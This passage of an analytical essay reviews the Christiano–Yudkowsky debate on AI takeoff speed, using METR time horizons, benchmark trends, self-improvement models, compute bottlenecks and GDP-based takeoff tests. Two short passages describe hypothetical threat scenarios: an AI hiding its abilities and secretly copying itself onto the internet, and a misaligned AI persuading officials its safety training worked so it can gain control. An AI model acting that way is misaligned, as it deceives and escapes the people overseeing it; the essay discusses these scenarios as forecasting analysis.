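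Christiano said he could believe a fourfold gain, though he suspected it was somewhat larger. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best method of the year before, which had been a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. He did not consider a series of 4x, 2x and 4x "mindblowing". The first two steps average about 2.8x a year, and at that rate the last step amounts to 16 months of progress in 12. Holden Karnofsky later contrasted this with a series of 4x, 2x and 100x, in which the last step would have equaled nearly four and a half years of progress.

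He also doubted that anyone had been trying very hard. SPR, a program from a small academic group, held the previous record, and EfficientZero roughly combined SPR's method of learning to predict a game with MuZero's method of searching ahead. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress. Even in that case, big progress would have counted against his view without refuting it.

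Yudkowsky thought this excused Christiano too easily. If researchers could neglect this problem for two years, he argued, they could also neglect whatever leads to AGI. Richard Ngo similarly argued that DeepMind considered learning from little data an important step towards AGI, so its failure to work on the problem would count against the idea that people work directly on what matters. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours was not an interesting goal even within that field, and had no economic value.

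Later that day he found that DeepMind had just published a very similar method, tested mostly on harder environments. A contact of Beth Barnes, another participant, said DeepMind had tried the main idea earlier, before it focused on learning from little data, and dropped it because it didn't help. So a small team hadn't really overtaken DeepMind.

When Karnofsky asked why a fourfold gain would falsify anything, Yudkowsky explained that he had first thought the gain was tenfold or a hundredfold. A fourfold gain over two years was standard for software, he said, and didn't challenge Christiano's view at all. On 26 November Christiano claimed some credit, saying that the gain seemed close to earlier progress and that DeepMind had a similar result and hadn't cared much about the measure. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano deserved credit for giving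 the actual outcome a higher probability.

Neither thought the point was worth much. Yudkowsky added that even very jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time. He therefore expected Christiano to win a little in most weeks, and expected to win back more himself every year or two. That is a reasonable way to keep score, but it means Yudkowsky needs a large win fairly often.

EfficientZero still held the Atari record more than a year later, though one researcher who had studied it closely had predicted that somebody would soon beat it. This could mean that the leap was bigger than Christiano thought, or that few people cared about the record.

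### The length of tasks AI can do

The most useful long record of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating each system's success rate to the time people needed. A system's time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

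METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The last row below is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update.

| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

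The steeper trend since 2023 depends partly on which tasks METR used. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Changing the tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them.

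Time horizons are also an uneven scale for measuring progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may just reflect AI passing through this easier range.

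That can't be the whole explanation, because the fast pace continued afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of a little over five hours, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. That is nearly three doublings in a year, though METR changed its tasks in between. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two.

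Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments for a burst of progress in 2025 as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such a burst might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without "any very large jumps".

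Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations, erred in the other direction. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, though, the step between them equals less than nine months of progress. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the step could have been much smaller or larger.

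### Did reasoning models speed things up?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025, the group estimated that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

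A further speed-up may have followed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of this. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson attributes some of the speed-up to progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

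These are changes in the rate of progress. After a year at twice the old rate, AI is one year ahead of the old trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Reasoning models also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, with weights anyone could download, in January 2025.

AI's usefulness in real work may be growing more slowly than the tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. The projected length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was 26.7 hours for September 2026, while the companies' figures work out at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Tasks inside a company are messier than METR's, and some may be impossible, so the figures aren't directly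 comparable. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

### Steep rises on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026.

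The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects and measures how often its work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a rate of 2.5% for the best system. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Steady improvement can produce curves like these. A common model of test scores gives the chance of solving a problem as 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), where *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. If all the problems are equally hard and ability rises one unit at a time, a score that starts at 5% goes to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. The middle steps add about 23 points each and the last one adds 7, though ability rises by the same amount every time. With one step every two months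 or so, the first and last scores match FrontierMath's at the start and end of its 14 months.

A project with many parts has a similar effect. If a client rejects a 20-part freelance job when any part is wrong, a system that gets each part right 83% of the time succeeds on about 2.5% of jobs. At 96% per part, it succeeds on about 44%. Cutting the error rate per part to about a quarter of its earlier level therefore raises the success rate about eighteenfold.

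The calculations show only that steady progress could explain the scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, as degrees do for temperature. If so, neither a smooth curve nor a steep one can show whether a model was a leap or a small step.

The steep part of the curve also matters because a client who pays only for finished work gets almost nothing from a system that gets 83% of the parts right. The system's value to that client therefore jumps even if its ability doesn't. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. However, different jobs have different thresholds, and the index reached 21% before it reached 41%.

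Some researchers also distrust smooth benchmark curves because a team can publish as soon as it beats the record slightly, which encourages people to look for small gains and report each one. Yudkowsky said that many machine translation researchers were adding "some tiny mod" to beat the record by 1.2% for a publication. Such a field will produce smooth curves on its own tests, whether or not it has neglected an idea that would bring a larger gain.

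The usual answer is that the same incentives will apply just before AGI, with far more money behind them. This argument holds if AGI grows out of a mature technology that thousands of people are already refining, but if AGI starts from a new idea, it will be early in its development, when progress tends to be most uneven.

### Which results count for whom

In 2021 Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI. Yudkowsky was willing to bet in principle, but not on predictions like "this graph will be on trend in 3 more years". He thought smooth graphs often stay smooth, but that people go wrong when they infer other things from them. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 correctly projected the growth of computing power. As Yudkowsky recalled, Moravec also concluded that machines would match people once they had enough computing power, without accounting for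 the need for the right algorithms. Christiano thought extending trends worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting.

The steady growth of METR's time horizon fits both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, though it slightly favors Christiano, who relied more on such trends. The steep rises in test scores also fit both views. The acceleration since 2024 does too, because Christiano always expected progress to speed up, and a new training method that doubles the pace of progress is modest by Yudkowsky's standards. AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which the two had bet on, came sooner than Christiano expected, but a fast trend can explain it without a jump.

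Yudkowsky and Christiano differed more clearly over what incomplete systems would be worth. In 2021 Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations and is "economically almost worthless". The systems of 2026 are still obviously incomplete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, including two tests of judgment described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations designed by AI systems useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet similar systems can do a week of programming, which favours Christiano, although Yudkowsky can still say that judgment is part of the missing core and that the jump will come when somebody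 supplies it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether language models would need a new architecture. Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that if GPT-style systems stalled and needed any architectural innovation to get much further, this would favour his view of human intelligence. Christiano objected that "any" made the condition too easy to meet, since developers had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Reasoning models use the same transformer architecture with different training, so they give little support to either side.

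Under Yudkowsky's own scoring method, five years of fairly smooth progress should change anyone's view only to a limited extent. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave a large jump in mainstream AI a 20% chance each year and Christiano gave it 5%. Five years without a jump would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4. If a jump had come in one of those years, the record would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about two.

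## Self-improvement: a steady ramp or a threshold

AI progress could be smooth for years and still end in a leap once AI does the research that improves AI. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Reactors with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical, but the chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second.

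Yudkowsky didn't dispute that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it, but he objected that Christiano let readers take "before" to mean five years when it could mean five days. People took about 10,000 years, a short time by the standards of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent for AI might take a month, or possibly an hour.

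### The multiplication factor

Suppose each improvement to AI leads to *k* more in the next round. If *k* is below 1, one improvement and all those that follow from it add up to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. If *k* is 1.001, the total grows without limit, but each round is only 0.1% larger than the last, so it takes about 693 rounds (ln 2/ln 1.001) for the size of a round to double.

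| Rounds completed | Total improvements, *k* = 0.999 | Total improvements, *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 693 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

This supports Yudkowsky's view, because a tiny difference in *k* determines whether the process dies out or never stops, and someone watching the first hundred rounds could hardly tell which will happen. But Christiano can reply that AI greatly multiplies human work even below the threshold. A *k* of 0.5 doubles the improvements people make, 0.9 multiplies them by ten, and 0.999 by about 1,000. If *k* rises gradually, AI will transform research well before *k* reaches 1.

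The builders of the first nuclear pile relied on this effect. As they added layers of graphite and uranium, they measured how strongly the pile multiplied neutrons and predicted almost exactly which layer would make it critical. So the analogy includes a warning sign, at least for people who know what to measure. How much warning they get depends on how quickly *k* rises. If *k* rises by 0.01 a month, it takes ten months to go from 0.9 to 1, but a single discovery that raises it from 0.5 to 1.1 gives no warning.

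The model also measures time in rounds instead of days. At one second per round, 693 rounds take less than 12 minutes, while at one month per round they take 58 years. The Chicago pile reached a factor of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly enough for its operators to shut it down. The doubling was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds later than the rest. In AI, training runs and experiments might cause a similar delay.

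*k* also doesn't have to stay constant. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that improvements might get harder to find as AI advances, which would keep *k* below 1 and make the process fade out. On Yudkowsky's view, an AI that gains the core of generality would be much better at finding improvements, so *k* would rise. The arithmetic doesn't determine which effect will be stronger.

Yudkowsky sketched one way a sudden takeoff might happen. DeepMind has an AI that is tentatively helping with a dozen internal experiments on smaller AIs. Its successor works on itself and gets substantially better at the job, so the excited staff give it ten times as much computing power. It then builds a deeply general AI, which realises that it should hide its abilities and secretly sets up a copy elsewhere on the internet. In this story, a mediocre self-improver comes first, but only briefly and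 inside one company.

One reader compared Yudkowsky's AI to a locomotive with a missing part, which moves at 1 km/h when people push it and accelerates to 100 km/h once the part is fitted. In this analogy, Christiano asks when the locomotive will reach 20 km/h, and by then it will already be accelerating. Another reader replied that the first steam engines were inefficient pumps, and that inventors took a long time to build one that could move its own weight. Both are right about steam, since a particular engine can start suddenly even if engines in general improved slowly. The analogy favours Christiano if many companies are already running poor engines when the good one starts.

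### When AI overtakes the researchers

Christiano's main argument against a sudden start concerns the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. He treated progress as the sum of a contribution from people and a faster-growing one from AI. AI overtakes people when it improves AI about as fast as they do, so if people need a year to double AI's abilities, AI will also need about a year at that point. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, since an AI that needed a year would already have overtaken them.

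After the crossover, each doubling makes the next one faster. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series adds up to 24 months. Research is twice as fast after 12 months, four times as fast after 18, eight times after 21 and 32 times after a little over 23. The explosion Christiano expected would therefore follow a year or more of obvious acceleration.

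The argument depends on AI's contribution rising smoothly past the human one. If it jumps from a hundredth of the human contribution to a hundred times the human contribution, AI never passes through the stage where it is about as fast as people. Christiano later accepted that such a jump was possible in principle, but wanted Yudkowsky to give a model of how it would happen. Christiano applied the same reasoning to prehistory, claiming that culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when that had been, and Christiano didn't name a date.

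A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay gave another reason to expect a gradual start. By the time any AI can improve itself by designing better chips, people using slightly weaker AI will already have spent years improving chips, so few easy gains will remain.

Christiano made one large exception. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started. By then, the AI would already be much better than people at the work. A strict ban on automated research could have this effect if it ended abruptly.

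Yudkowsky also pressed Christiano on what would count as AI making research twice as fast. He asked whether it would be enough for AI to help design a chip that let people write a paper in one month instead of two, or whether journal editors had to get faster too. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including its actual bottlenecks. He said he would turn out to have been wrong if a human gatekeeper always set the pace, because AI would then never double the field's output.

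### What to put on the vertical axis

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that nobody can measure the speed of AI progress. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. He felt that AI had moved faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but admitted he couldn't say what had been moving.

Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, and how quickly results in a given field improve, in quality or revenue, when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano accepted that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

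AI companies have since published a possible axis, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's record of this loss a month after OpenAI released its own. Loss helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Automated research depends heavily on those skills.

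Even with a good measure, researchers must choose a scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points but exponential in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. The paper also warns against relying on METR's time horizon here, because it would become infinite if AI never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

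Yudkowsky was right that the field has no agreed scale for measuring intelligence as a whole, but the crossover argument only requires comparing what people and AI contribute to the same research. Companies have started to estimate this.

### From analogies to parameters

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measured AI by the "effective compute" used to train it rather than by its intelligence. Effective compute is spending on the largest training run multiplied by computation per dollar and by the quality of the software. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

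If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, and closing the gap would take eight years. A more detailed model with additional bottlenecks raised this to 12 years. When Davidson let partly automated research speed up later research, the figure fell to five, and allowing for uncertainty about the inputs gave a median of about three years. In a tenth of the simulations, the transition took less than ten months.

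Davidson's model can't show that a jump is unlikely, because he assumed two things that Yudkowsky rejected: that abilities improve continuously with research effort, and that existing methods lead all the way to AGI.

Later models focus on software, which AI could improve without waiting for new chips. Many use the equation d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*, where *A* measures AI's ability and *c* is a constant. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Davidson and colleagues used a version in 2026 that assumes AI can already do research as well as people and defines *A* as AI's efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run.

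In this version, *r* equals 1 + λ − β. The term λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The term β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. This is Yudkowsky's threshold in a new form, and the table shows its effect if the first doubling takes 12 months.

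| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Never ends |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | Never ends |

Christiano's series of 12, 6 and 3 months corresponds to *r* = 2, which in this model requires λ = 1 and β = 0, so researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. His example is the fastest case the model allows with a fixed supply of chips, and any realistic difficulty slows it down. The model does have Yudkowsky's threshold, but crossing it by a small margin produces an explosion that takes 15 years.

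The Forethought paper adds that each round of improvement takes time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a series much like Christiano's, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. For such a series to finish in a finite time, the length of a round must shrink towards zero. AI can already rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. A better way of training a model takes months to develop, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

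If no doubling can take less than a month, Christiano's series goes 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 months and so on. AI's capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows about 4,000-fold in the year after the first four doublings. The paper expects something like this, with growth speeding up, then settling at a much faster steady rate and finally levelling off. It also notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, without any explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

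### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think, so thinking much faster may speed up progress only moderately. Estimates of this effect vary widely. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain from AI would have to be about ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and disagrees strongly. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and interprets the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as implying about eightfold.

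Suppose that, with a fixed supply of chips, progress is proportional to the speed of research labour raised to some power. That power is about 0.43 on Redwood's guess, 0.33 on the AI Futures figure and 0.19 on Anthropic's. If researchers worked 100 times as fast, progress would then speed up about 7 times on Redwood's guess, 5 times on the AI Futures figure and 2.4 times on Anthropic's. A 7-fold speedup could make full automation dramatic even if nobody built another data centre, while a 2.4-fold speedup would be close to what a new training method has brought in the past.

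In the fast view described on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, AI that improves only software becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. That AI then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. In its account of the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chipmaking, so people see physical signs of it earlier and the transformation takes years. Cotra describes AI capabilities in the AI Futures model as growing rapidly but smoothly, so even some of the fastest forecasts now involve no sudden jump.

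### How much AI research AI now does

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This agrees with the company's risk report from that month, in which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

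METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, but Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this refers to "well specified tasks". METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, but warned that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations.

AI is also getting better at deciding what research to do, which many people expected to remain a human skill for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

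In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a similar skill from outside the companies. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and measured how much computing power each needed for experiments to reach a given score. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

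This matters for the computing bottleneck because a researcher who needs half as much computation per result can get twice as many results from the same chips. But the test covers only eight problems, and the models didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving. The estimate of three months is also uncertain, with a range of 1.7 to 5 months.

These results fit Christiano's prediction of partial automation better than the picture Yudkowsky gave in 2021. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him if the decisive prototype came from people who had not used AI to automate large parts of their research, because earlier versions weren't useful enough or big companies hadn't adopted them. But one of the leading companies has adopted AI throughout its research while the systems are still plainly incomplete. The sharp change in TasteVal's trend is also consistent with Christiano's view, since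 he expected the pace to change quite quickly once AI's contribution caught up with people's.

But "gradual" here means a matter of months. AI's share of the work at Anthropic rose at least 26-fold in half a year, and the effect of each further step gets larger:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if people do the rest at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
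| 99% | 100 times |

Raising automation from 90% to 99% has a much larger effect than raising it from nothing to 50%, so a steady rise can still feel like a threshold. Computing power would limit the speed-up well before it reached 100 times, but how much it would do so depends on the disputed estimates above. If the last few percent includes whatever Yudkowsky means by the core of generality, AI could spend a long time just short of full automation and then improve abruptly when someone supplies that core.

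Better measurements would be of limited help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the total would never reach infinity in a finite time. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and adds that almost all the useful data on automated research comes from what companies choose to release.

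## Would investment and economic growth come first

Christiano expected heavy investment in AI well before anyone built AGI. If weaker systems were useful, customers would pay for them and investors would pay to improve them. In September 2021 he told Yudkowsky what he would count as things getting crazy: Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers expanding so fast that they bid up the prices of their inputs, and AI companies' valuations rising enough to let them put a significant fraction of world output into research and new computing clusters.

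He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and guessed that this would grow to trillions. Most of the money would come from investors hoping for later profits, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Google already made up about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10 or 20%. He didn't expect every industry to boom, and thought steel production might even fall as manufacturers switched to making computers.

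The spending matters to the dispute because a crowded, well-funded field leaves less room for one project to leap ahead. Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if people were "jumping from $100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year". A sudden increase in spending can produce a sudden jump in capability, as DeepMind's spending did in Go.

Yudkowsky called the trillions "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought investment would rise quickly only if AI could earn huge profits that regulators were unable to block, and he expected them to block most of those profits. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years. Perfect translation software would leave the legal barriers to trade and migration in place. The company that ended the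 world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

His main exception was Bitcoin, which had held off regulators long enough to become worth a trillion dollars and consume huge amounts of electricity and computing power. He could imagine AI doing the same, for instance through chatbots that charm lonely people into handing over their income, but he didn't think this was likely.

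Christiano replied that explosive growth would start in factories, chips, robots, solar panels and mining equipment, rather than in housing and healthcare, two of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. He found it improbable that every country would refuse to build these things. Shulman went through the US economy sector by sector and came to a similar conclusion. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars and can move to friendly jurisdictions. Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels are worth around a trillion dollars, and the law mostly allows them to replace staff with machines. Software companies can automate their own work with almost no regulation. Even in medicine, a licensed doctor could see more patients by passing on a machine's advice.

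Yudkowsky thought this list included favorable factors but no disasters. He said the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would let companies build vaccine factories and sell the vaccine before American approval. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth already reflects a normal rate of blunders. His reply is a good answer to the claim that regulation will stop AI from adding much to output, but it doesn't show that AI will have time to do so before it becomes dangerous.

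Christiano forecast more specifically that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, though it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a bad year such as 2020. But he said if 10% growth came "in a way that was clearly about AI tech becoming that ubiquitous", he would accept it as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

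Yudkowsky also conceded that if the production of computing power made up 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, this would look like part of a sudden takeoff, because AI would be speeding up the manufacture of its own hardware. Total output would rise only modestly, so growth in that sector may be more informative than growth in the whole economy.

### A fast-growing sector in a large economy

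Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually without meeting this definition. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it will hardly affect total output until shortly before it dominates.

Suppose the rest of the economy starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI starts at 0.1 and triples every year:

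| Year | Rest of the economy | AI | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 24.3 | 16% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 72.9 | 37% |
| 7 | 123.0 | 218.7 | 78% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 656.1 | 129% |

AI grows at the same rate throughout, but in year 3 the economy would seem to be having an ordinary good year. Less than four years later, output starts doubling every year.

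The result of the test depends on how fast the AI sector grows. The next table looks at the moment when the first one-year doubling begins, counting any twelve months and not just calendar years:

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of output at that moment | Growth of total output over the four years before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 | 49% | 2.2 times | Slow |
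| 4 | 33% | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3 times | Fast |

The boundary is at about 3.2. In a reply to the post, Christiano used nearly the same model but left out growth in the rest of the economy, which put the boundary at 3. He thought the output of general AI systems was already growing faster than that, but expected several things to slow it down. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, which raises output earlier. Research also needs computers and experiments, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the results. And once companies are investing hundreds of billions, they can't keep multiplying the amount every year.

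He also saw reasons for a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. AI could then speed up its own development once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff under his own test from 30% to between 40 and 50%. But nearly all of this was for outcomes close to the boundary. His probability for the kind of leap that MIRI's researchers described had fallen below 10%, so he had become more confident in gradual takeoff, the view the test was meant to express.

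He admitted that the result may also depend on how much value statisticians assign to AI's research compared with other mental work. He thought the most charitable version of his claim would use the valuations of alien accountants who looked at Earth and estimated what its assets would eventually be worth. By that standard, he considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. This may be a fair account of what he believed, but nobody can observe those valuations, so it loses the appeal of the original test, which anybody could check.

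### Control can change hands before output rises

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) raised a more basic objection. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. The abilities AI needs to bring this about may differ from those it needs to accelerate the economy, and in each case some time passes before the abilities take effect. Anyone who uses economic output as a guide to the danger has to show that the point of no return and faster economic growth will come close together.

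He thought the point of no return would probably come first. To accelerate the world economy, AI must do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies must design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Influencing a government might take only one very clever AI that costs $1 million a day to run. If its safety training had failed, this AI could help persuade officials that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would already be saying. Rival states might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

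Kokotajlo described two futures in which the growth test gives the wrong answer. In the first, AI improves gradually, companies sell very profitable applications, and everyone is alarmed. But new technology takes several years to spread through the economy, and an AGI gains control before that happens. Growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, though people had plenty of warning.

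In the second scenario, a government takes over its country's large computing centres and trains an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output can therefore double over four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test, even though control was lost almost at once.

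He preferred to judge takeoff by whether smaller failures come before large ones, how varied the leading systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the most advanced, and how strange the world has become. These measures are closer to what people in the dispute cared about. But he accepted that they are much harder to measure, so they would make poor terms for a bet.

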